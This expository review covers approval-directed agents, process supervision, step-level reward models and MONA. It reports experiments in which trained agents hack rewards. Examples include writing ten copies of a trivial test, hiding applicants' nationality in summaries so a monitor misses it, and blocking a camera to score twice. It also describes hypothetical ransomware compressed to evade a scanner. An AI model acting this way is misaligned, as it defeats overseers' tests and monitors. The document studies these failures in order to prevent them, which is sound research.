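Demski saw two remaining problems: whether we can trust a learned model of human judgment, and how such an agent could compete with one that plans ahead. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI with brain-like learning, discussed them in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). Byrnes doesn't expect IDA, Christiano's amplification programme, to work, but he thinks approval-direction may be worth saving.

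The current human can't personally judge every plan the AI considers. Byrnes points out that a person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and he thinks a useful amount of AI work would require billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be in a form no human could read. A learned substitute therefore has to do the judging, and its judgments may drift from what the person would say. The substitute also lacks any knowledge the person lacks. If the AI is inventing nanotechnology and has an idea its supervisor has never heard of, a faithful copy of the supervisor has no basis for approving or rejecting it.

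Byrnes argues that people already do something similar, though he doesn't solve either problem. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it and feels bad, even if the real Hugh would never find out. The imagined Hugh plays the same role in Alex's thinking as the current human does in Demski's scheme. Byrnes concedes that other motives could outweigh this one.

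A commenter on the post doubted that this kind of approval could be kept accurate, because no feedback would correct the imagined judge if it came to approve of things that aren't good. The commenter also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was mainly driven by the approval of fictional or historical figures. People in those fields seemed to want the approval of other living people.

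Byrnes answered that he had no plan for building safe AI and was only trying to understand a mechanism. If a few people sometimes act on their self-image, even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it, then a brain can work that way and we can study how. This answers the point about what mainly drives people, since one real case is enough to show that the mechanism is possible. But it leaves the missing feedback unexplained, because someone can be proud of their honesty for decades and still be mistaken about what honesty requires.

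He returned to the problem four months later in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), partly as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that people behave badly without social contact, or with unchecked power over others, which suggests that imagined approval needs occasional correction from real people. The optimist hopes that an AI could be built to need less correction. Byrnes also describes a dilemma about the learned judge. If developers keep updating it with new human labels, the AI will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what people intended. If they stop updating it, its old lessons lose their meaning as the AI's understanding of the world changes. He leans towards continuing to update, partly because human society already lives with the first problem.

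By then Byrnes had also become more doubtful about making an AI care about one person's approval. Hugh may sometimes approve when the AI hasn't been honest, so the AI may learn to pursue his expressions of approval by seeming honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier to learn than being honest. He expects an AI that wants immediate approval to become a flatterer and one that wants eventual approval to resort to brainwashing. He now tentatively prefers an AI that dislikes being confused and comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, even when the people it works for would rather not hear it.

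## Does grading each reasoning step keep foresight with the evaluator?

Christiano's weak chess player would miss a queen sacrifice but could often tell which line of play was worth examining next. Process supervision applies the same idea to reasoning. An evaluator scores the steps a model takes to reach an answer or a plan, not only the end result. In the best-known version, a language model writes out a solution line by line and a person marks each line as right or wrong. Researchers also use the name for several other arrangements, and only some of them keep foresight with the evaluator.

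### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in 2022 by Ought, a research nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant. They describe a spectrum of machine learning systems. At one end, developers optimise a whole system for its final results. At the other, developers break a task into parts that people understand, and they supervise each part directly. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before anyone had seen it unfold in space because they understood the plan and the modules it consisted of.

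Their first reason for preferring process is that many important tasks have no timely outcomes to train on. A developer who trains an AI to keep people watching videos gets results within minutes, but one who trains it to forecast the long-term effects of a vaccine might wait decades. Policy and theoretical research have the same problem. If developers can only train on outcomes, AI will get good at predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead but stay bad at predicting them 30 years ahead.

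The second reason is that a capable system will eventually game any measure of outcomes. Such measures can't fully distinguish good outcomes from ones that only seem good, and compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution may be easier than doing the job.

One of their examples is an AI that advises a business. Training on outcomes would reinforce decisions that look good in hindsight, based on returns, while training on process would reinforce decisions that look good in foresight to a supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools. The supervisor's judgment is approval in the sense used in the previous sections.

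The supervisor still needs reason to believe that good steps lead to good results. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person by checking whether each study was a randomised trial on similar people with a low risk of bias. These criteria are sensible largely because researchers have seen weaker studies mislead them. Similarly, the telescope's engineers could test many of its parts on the ground. Forecasters looking 30 years ahead have much less such experience to draw on. Process supervision lets an evaluator reuse what a field has learned about which methods work, but it can't supply that knowledge where the field lacks it.

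### The first experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems that a model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where the written reasoning contains a mistake.

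One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions that people had written. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but the rate of trace error, meaning mistakes in the reasoning, was 19.8% for the first model and 11.4% for the second. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The first model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the correct answer, 12.

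The researchers also trained reward models to score solutions step by step. For the outcome version, they labelled every step of a solution correct if its final answer was right. For the process version, people looked for the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and only the steps before it counted as correct. When these reward models chose among the imitator's solutions, the outcome version reduced the trace error to 4.4% and the process version to 3.5%. That gap is too small to mean much, because the raters often disagreed about what was a mistake.

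The outcome version did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Although it was trained on final-answer labels, its scores agreed with them only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for people's step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

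*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and a process reward model learned to predict these grades. For each of 500 test problems, the reward model chose one of 1,860 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

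The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. They trained these on identical solutions with different kinds of label, using the large process reward model in place of human graders. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The researchers think this is because step labels show where a solution failed, not only that it failed. They attribute the near tie in the earlier study to its small number of step labels.

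OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the result as a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. The company added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics. The experiment also can't show what a model would learn to do to earn high step scores, because Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among solutions, never to train the model that wrote them.

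### Why a line of algebra needs little foresight

Evaluators need unusually little foresight to grade mathematics. One problem that Lightman and colleagues gave their graders leads to the equation 5x = 2(3x − 7). If the next line is 5x = 6x − 14, a grader can confirm it from the previous line, regardless of the rest of the solution. An evaluator deciding whether a company should send an email can't judge it only from what came before, because the email's value depends on what the recipient does with it. Lightman and colleagues' graders could also see the correct final answer, and the graders in the study by Uesato and colleagues had a complete model solution.

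Even in mathematics, a step can be correct without being useful. Lightman and colleagues told graders to mark a step positive only if it was correct and made progress, and neutral if it was merely correct. In an early phase, graders labelled several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made almost no progress.

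When the researchers switched to grading solutions that the model had already written in full, it hardly mattered whether a neutral step counted as good or bad. The process reward model scored 78.2% under one choice and 77.4% under the other. This makes sense, since a finished solution has either reached an answer or not. The grader doesn't have to predict whether a line of reasoning will lead somewhere, unlike an evaluator who guides an agent one step at a time.

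### Computing step labels from outcomes

Human grades are expensive, so other researchers looked for a way to compute them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from that step, and the score is

(number of completions that reach the correct answer) / N

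They also use a cruder version that scores a step 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the original formula estimates the expected return when the completer takes over after the step. This is an action value, but it is based on the completer's later choices rather than the best possible ones.

Suppose a model mistakenly writes 5x = 6x − 7 in the problem above. A human grader would mark the line wrong. But the completer might correct the mistake in three of eight attempts and reach the correct answer of 14. The line would then score 0.375, or 1 on the cruder version.

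Wang and colleagues labelled some 440,000 solutions this way without human graders. Training on the resulting step scores raised the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1%, while training on an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) made the labelling more efficient. Its method runs completions from the middle of a solution to see which half contains the first error, then searches that half in the same way.

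Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that human graders judge whether the current step is correct, while rollout labels estimate whether the solution will succeed. They trained the same kind of reward model on labels from different sources. The table gives each model's combined score out of 100 for finding the first error in a solution, or recognising that there is none, and its accuracy at picking the best of eight solutions.

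| Source of the step labels | Labelled examples | Finding the first error | Picking the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model that judged each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Rollout labels were the worst for finding errors but slightly better than the other two for picking right answers, as we might expect if they measure likely success. But the differences in the last column are small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers beat all three, at 66.2%. *SCAN* (2025) traces the errors in rollout labels to the completer, which makes its own mistakes and can fail after a good step.

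When developers compute step labels from rollouts, the information about each step's later effects comes from outcomes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the evaluator contributes no foresight. This method works in mathematics because a program can finish the solution and compare it with a known answer.

### Adding up the step scores

Grading every step removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking only if training also reinforces each step by its own score alone. In the tests-and-code example, each step had its own grade, but training added the scores together, so the agent wrote trivial tests.

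In one experiment, Uesato and colleagues trained a model this way, treating each step as its own episode. The model generated 96 versions of the next line, the process reward model chose one, and the solution continued from there. The model then learned to imitate the finished solutions. Its final-answer error was 12.9% and its trace error was 3.8%. Choosing whole solutions with the outcome reward model gave 12.7% and 3.4%, so the short horizon barely raised either error rate on these problems.

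Many other projects use a longer horizon. Wang and colleagues gave a reward after each step but trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that normally credits an action with later rewards as well. If the scores already estimate the chance of success, adding them up counts the same success several times. A solution in three steps that each score 0.9 receives a total of 2.7, while the same argument cut into nine such steps receives 8.1. This rewards the agent for padding its solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on summed step scores quickly learned to write highly rated preliminary steps without solving the problem.

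### Grading a proposal before anyone acts on it

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the term "process-based supervision" for something that doesn't involve grading reasoning. Byrnes understood what Karnofsky meant only after they exchanged 7,000 words of comments, and he explained it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* in 2023.

The AI first thinks, perhaps for hours, without access to the internet or people. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. Usually a simple program carries out the proposal. Occasionally, evaluators stop the process and judge how sensible the proposal looks before anyone acts on it. Training uses this judgment to adjust only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step.

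The AI's thinking can be completely unreadable. Byrnes first objected that calling this approach process-based was "almost a shell game", since every proposal is the outcome of a hidden process. He came to see that the important feature is instead that no training signal passes through real actions and their consequences. Farquhar and colleagues later built MONA on the same principle, and Byrnes added "MONA" to his title.

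Byrnes agrees that training an AI on evaluators' judgments instead of outcomes solves one problem. Under ordinary training, an AI might gain a little influence or money without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and so learn to do more of it. Training on judgments prevents this because it never rewards the AI for the results of real actions. The AI will still learn to make proposals look better than they are, and even to mislead evaluators about things they can't check. Byrnes accepts Karnofsky's view that this is much less dangerous than learning to seize power.

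His main objection is that the AI might not get anything important done. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. Only someone who knows the design in detail can tell whether this is a good idea. The AI is not itself aiming for the project to succeed, so the evaluators have to be able to pick this proposal out of a thousand or a million similar-looking ones. In the worst case, they would have to redo most of the project to judge a single email.

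Steps meant to gather information are also hard to grade. Byrnes imagines an AI that says it is unsure about laser safety rules and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The AI may already know the rules and have learned that such requests score well. The evaluators can ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but then they end up rewarding purchases that would clear up their own confusion instead of the AI's.

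The AI would also pass up moves like Christiano's queen sacrifice. Byrnes's example is move 37 in a game of Go between the program AlphaGo and a human champion. The move was effective, but experts said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing like that.

Finally, Byrnes doubts that short-horizon grading keeps the AI from developing long-term goals. Predicting what will happen later helps the AI predict what evaluators will approve of, since evaluators care about later outcomes. He expects the AI to develop preferences about the future as it learns to make these predictions, and training would not correct those preferences as long as they helped it score well.

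Byrnes says his view assumes that future AI will learn much as a human brain does within a lifetime, and that it might not apply to language models. This caveat matters most for the aeroplane example. If only the evaluators' score steered the AI towards useful steps, they would need to find one proposal in a million. But a language model already tends to propose sensible steps because it has learned from human text, so the evaluators may only need to adjust that tendency. The objection about learning seems harder to answer. An evaluator could read the AI's notes to see what it is unsure about, but if the notes affect the score, the AI has a reason to write whatever makes its request look good.

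### The turn back to outcomes

Since 2025, much of the work on training models to reason has rewarded correct final answers instead of grading each step. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, almost entirely on whether its final answers were correct, with the only other reward being for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. During training, its average score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody graded its reasoning.

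DeepSeek chose not to grade individual reasoning steps. Its researchers suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and they had seen models learn to exploit reward models during long training runs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the researchers had tried process reward models early on and given up, because it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right.

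*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that using a separate process reward model (a step grader) to choose among answers from DeepSeek-R1 or a similar model brought little or no benefit, and sometimes did worse than taking the most common answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gives two practical reasons for the loss of interest in step graders. Step labels are expensive, and most openly available graders could process only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the new models might write 32,000.

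These results come mainly from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. R1-Zero's success doesn't refute Ought's first argument, which was about tasks where nobody can check the answer. For general questions, DeepSeek went back to judgments. It trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies judged by another language model, and used such reward models only in the last 400 steps of training because longer use risked reward hacking. For helpfulness, this reward model scored only the final summary and ignored the reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that step grading is unnecessary when answers can be checked, but that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for tasks like creative writing.

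The shift does weaken the hope that developers would choose process supervision because it performs better. Stuhlmüller and Byun had anticipated this. They wrote that once developers track an overall measure of success, they can almost always improve it by training the whole system on it, and that the parts then lose their separate meaning.

Work on step graders has continued, mostly in fields where each step follows strict rules. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) presents a grader for long reasoning in mathematics and science. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes graders that reason in writing before they give a score. They do better on hard problems, but once they mark one step as wrong, they are more likely to mark later steps wrong too. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader to assess proofs in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This avoids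 both the cost of human graders and the errors of a completer. But Lean can only establish that a step is valid, so the method doesn't help judge what an action in the world will lead to.

Step grading also relies on the written steps being the ones that produce the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside its network and never appear in the text. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves evaluators with less reasoning to grade.

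## What happens when an agent is trained one step at a time?

One-step training doesn't require the agent's reasoning to be readable, because the evaluator scores only what the agent does or proposes. The most familiar example is ordinary RLHF, which scores each chatbot reply before anyone sees how the user responds. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a task with a horizon of one.

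The rater therefore has to imagine the rest of the conversation. If a user asks a vague question, the chatbot can answer straight away or ask for details. Shani and colleagues point out that a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing the user's next message and how the chatbot responds to it. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but be part of a good strategy.

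### Scoring a reply or a whole conversation

Multi-turn RLHF removes this burden by having the evaluator compare two finished conversations. Training then applies that preference to every reply in the conversations. Shani and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher who had to explain a topic to a simulated student. The teacher didn't know in advance how each student preferred to learn. Some students, for example, liked discussion and grew anxious in lectures. Gemini Ultra, a large language model, stood in for the human raters.

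The researchers compared training on whole conversations with two kinds of one-step training. In one, the rater compared two possible replies by their likely effect on the whole conversation, which this report calls far-sighted approval. In the other, a simulation continued the conversation from each reply, and the rater compared the endings. Training on whole conversations worked better than either. With the same RLHF method for both teachers, Gemini rated the teacher trained on whole conversations above the one trained on predicted effects in 55% of comparisons when the teachers were small language models, and in 82% when they were larger.

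One-step training did not work clearly better when the evaluator saw simulated endings than when it had to predict them. Shani and colleagues suggest that the simulated endings go out of date, because they show how the original teacher would have continued and the teacher changes during training. Their experiment is good evidence that single replies are hard to judge. It provides little evidence about reward hacking because Gemini both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so a teacher that had learned to get high ratings from Gemini without teaching well would have looked like a success.

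Training over longer horizons doesn't fix a faulty reward model either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also notes that training on single replies can favor the current turn over the conversation as a whole. But in its multi-turn run, where the agent's reward was the average score of its replies, the agent exploited some of the same weaknesses as the single-turn agent, such as the reward model's tendency to give higher scores to replies that stack several questions.

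Training over many steps seems to teach persistence. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small language model before and after training on whole-episode rewards. They scored both versions' next actions in the same situations. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid puzzle, but after the researchers inserted a mistake, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7%. An agent trained one step at a time could also learn to recover, provided the evaluator sees the mistake and approves of the step that repairs it.

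Most developers use long horizons where they can. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, found that nearly all software for training language models sets the discount factor γ to 1. For a chatbot, this is compatible with one-step training because the "steps" are the words of a single reply, which all share one score. But if an episode covers fifty actions by a software agent, the same setting passes the final reward back to the first action without discounting it.

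Data for judging long conversations are scarce. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that widely used preference datasets mostly compare single exchanges, or conversations that differ only in their last turn. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model to infer a score for each turn from the final outcome.

### One-step training with foresight from outcomes

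A method from Meta shows that an agent trained one step at a time can get its foresight from recorded outcomes rather than from an evaluator's judgment. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) train agents for conversations with a measurable result, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint, without simulating the customers. They deploy the current agent, record its conversations, and train a model to predict from any reply how well the conversation will end. They then train the agent one reply at a time, using these predictions as the score, and deploy the new version to collect fresh conversations, which also addresses the problem of outdated endings.

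The method relies on the policy improvement theorem. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return if the agent gives reply a in situation s and then continues as it did before. If a new agent's replies have at least as high an expected Q as the old agent's in every situation, its expected return over the whole conversation is at least as high. This is because switching to a better reply at one turn can't lower the expected return, and neither can then doing the same at the next turn. The method outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn alternatives in six kinds of simulated negotiation.

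The agent here is trained one step at a time, but its foresight comes from outcomes. In the tests-and-code example, suppose a few recorded episodes happen to contain trivial tests. These episodes earned 1.8 in total, against 1.5 for episodes with thorough tests. A model that learns to predict totals will score trivial tests higher, and a one-step agent trained on its scores will start writing them. Jiang and colleagues want outcomes to shape each reply because they trust the outcome they measure. Anyone who uses one-step training to prevent multi-step reward hacking also has to keep outcomes out of the score.

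### How MONA changes the objective

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, combines a one-step horizon with a score based on the evaluator's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues get from ordinary training to MONA in two changes. The table shows what the agent is trained to maximise when it chooses an action, where r₁ is the reward for that action and r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards for later ones.

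| Kind of training | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … |
| One-step | r₁ |
| MONA | r₁ + approval of the present action |

In the maze from the first section, only the move that reaches the exit earns a reward. An agent with the middle objective would learn only that last move, since every earlier move scores zero. Approval for moves that lead towards the exit lets the agent learn the earlier moves too.

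The change to the training program is small. The agent plays through whole episodes as usual. The program then cuts each episode into single steps, adds the evaluator's approval to each step's reward, and passes the steps to a standard algorithm as if each were a complete episode. The agent still faces situations that its earlier actions created, but an action gets no credit for rewards that arrive later.

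Approval can come from a person, a reward model, a written formula or another AI. Judging an action can take far longer than the action itself. The agent may explain its reasons first, although this gives it another way to mislead the evaluator. The main restriction is that approval must not depend on observing the action's actual consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues also use the policy improvement theorem. If approval equals the return an expert could expect by taking over after the agent's action, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation, whereas an agent that copied the expert perfectly would only match the expert. This result applies to performance on the measured reward, and it assumes the approval is exactly right and the agent maximises it perfectly.

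### What the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about incentives. They draw each decision as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the decision.

Under ordinary training, an action affects the present situation, which affects the next one, and so on to the end of the episode. Rewards count at every step, so the agent has an incentive to influence all later situations and scores. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and approval. The agent then has an incentive to influence those two and the immediate situation they depend on, but not later situations or scores.

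An agent trained one step at a time is still rewarded for misleading the evaluator about its present action, but no longer for giving up some approval now to make the evaluator easier to fool later.

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns to make money on a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. If the developers train it in the ordinary way against a program that scans outgoing code, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, even if nobody has anticipated the trick, because the evaluator sees no benefit in it. This argument holds when compressing and sending are separate steps. If the agent does both in one step, and the scanner's alarm lowers the score for that step, one-step training rewards the compression just as ordinary training does.

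The theorem is about what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee how a trained agent will behave. An agent might also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well on its own. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on three tasks. In the two tasks with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether rewards from the second step counted towards the first.

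The tests-and-code example comes from the first task. The agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A second copy of Gemini checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

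After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each kind, the ordinary agents had the higher measured return, but the MONA agents did better on a separate set of good tests not used in training. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, but only the ordinary ones learned to rely on it.

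In the second task, the agent had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first wrote a summary, and a monitor (again a copy of Gemini) penalised any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application, seeing only the summary. It gained 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and lost 1 if it didn't.

The researchers invented the applications so that cheating would earn a higher score. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. After that, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Nationality therefore predicted the label perfectly, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

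The MONA agents reached roughly that limit. The ordinary agents went well past it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either group. The ordinary agents' summaries conveyed nationality without mentioning it. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the old label. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly moved.

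The ordinary agents may have learned to hide what they were doing even without the monitor's penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out and conveyed it indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality from the start, which made the indirect method easier to learn.

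They also checked whether the hack took two steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in training, the copy could use the hidden information almost as well as the agent. Later the agent gained an advantage, which suggests it had learned to write and read the summaries in a coordinated way.

The evaluator contributed very little foresight in either task. In the worked example from the first section, the evaluator slightly favoured thorough tests, but the real one did not. Ten copies of one correct test could earn full marks, and harder tests carried a risk of mistakes. The monitor in the loan task had almost nothing to do. One-step training succeeded mainly because it gave Gemini no strong incentive to abandon the fairly sensible tests and neutral summaries it already tended to write. This is a benefit, since ordinary training destroyed those habits. But these two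 experiments don't show that an evaluator's foresight can teach an agent good long-term behaviour it doesn't already have.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, tests that more directly, because its agents start with no learned behavior. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to score only once. If the agent first pushes one box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes into the hole and score twice.

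The researchers calculated approval as how good each situation would be for an agent that always behaved as intended. Agents trained one step at a time on this approval pushed in a single box, while agents with a long horizon blocked the camera. The result held both for a method that calculates the best action exactly and for a neural network that learned by trial and error. The evaluator supplied all the foresight here, and that foresight was perfect because it came from a program that already had the solution.

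Farquhar and colleagues also report an unsuccessful experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether one-step training would prevent it.

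### Between one step and the whole episode

MONA has an intermediate version that counts the rewards of the next few steps and leaves the rest to the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues call it M-step myopia, where M is the number of steps. For three steps, the agent maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + approval

where the approval now covers the prospects after the third step. With M equal to 1 this is the basic method, and with M equal to the length of the episode it is ordinary training.

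Heavier discounting would also shorten an agent's horizon, but more gradually. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for about 12% of its value. With a three-step limit, a reward in the fourth step doesn't count directly. It can still affect the first action indirectly, because that action's value depends on how the agent will choose its second and third actions, and the horizons for those actions extend past the third step. Farquhar and colleagues say that the results of this indirect effect are hard to predict, though probably less harmful than optimising for the distant rewards outright.

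Agents with longer horizons are usually more capable and have more opportunity for hacking, but there are exceptions. Suppose one path gives 1, 0 and 90 points over three steps, and another gives 0, 9 and −100. Without approval or discounting, a one-step agent takes the first path because 1 is more than 0. A two-step agent takes the second because 9 is more than 1, and ends up with −91 points instead of 91. A three-step agent takes the first path again. The one-step agent did better than the two-step agent only by luck, but the example shows that looking further ahead doesn't always raise the return.

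In the camera task, the researchers varied both the horizon and the amount of random error added to the approval. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. With very noisy approval, one-step agents often failed to get any box into the hole. A longer horizon helped because agents could then discover for themselves that pushing a box in earns a point. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizon did the task well without hacking.

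Agents trained without any approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents trained with very noisy approval. Very noisy approval can therefore be worse than none, at least when the agent can find the reward without help.

These errors were random, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a single false belief, such as an evaluator thinking that cameras don't matter. To choose the right horizon, designers also need some idea of how long a hack would take. In another version of the task, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers of real systems won't know how complicated the hack is and will have to guess cautiously.

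Another experiment tested whether MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering a hack. The researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack and switched to pushing in a single box, in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. Three runs gave similar results. The approval was again perfect, so the experiment shows that one-step training can remove a hack when the evaluator's scores favour the right behaviour. It didn't test an evaluator who can't tell that anything is wrong.

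### Replacing the perfect evaluator

MONA has had little direct follow-up. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent researcher's project, addresses the most obvious gap by replacing the perfect approval with approval from a learned model.

Heath first summarised the data the MONA team had released for the neural-network version of the task. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With perfect approval and one-step training, hacking fell to 0.0% and the intended behaviour rose to 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

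For the new part, Heath trained two simple models on examples of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases and failed at the task in most cases.

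These were small pilot runs. The best one had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking may only mean that training stopped too early. Longer training could produce a competent and honest agent or bring back the hack.

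Heath's evaluator also learned from examples already labelled as hacks, an advantage that real evaluators may lack. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work against hacks that nobody has identified. A harder test would be to train the evaluator only on ordinary good and bad moves, and then check whether the agent finds a way to block the camera.

### How large should a step be?

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks, which is the most important limit that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Once the tests exist, this takes only one action, so one-step training rewards it as readily as ordinary training does. The penalty for long programs helped discourage this hack, but it was a separate fix for a problem the researchers knew about.

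Many tasks have a natural step size, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues add that a step must be small enough to judge accurately and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. A step could be quite long for a weak agent, but they say the safe size might be very small for an agent far more capable than people, and nobody knows how small.

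A drawback of smaller steps is that the evaluator has to supply more of the foresight. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new system. If the whole move is one step, the evaluator can inspect the finished work, but the agent has had thousands of chances to hide a shortcut in it. If every command is a step, each one is easy to read, but the evaluator has thousands to score and has to know whether renaming a particular folder now will help or cause trouble two hours later. A sensible size is probably somewhere in between, such as copying and checking one department's records, where the evaluator can see a result and still understand how the agent got it.

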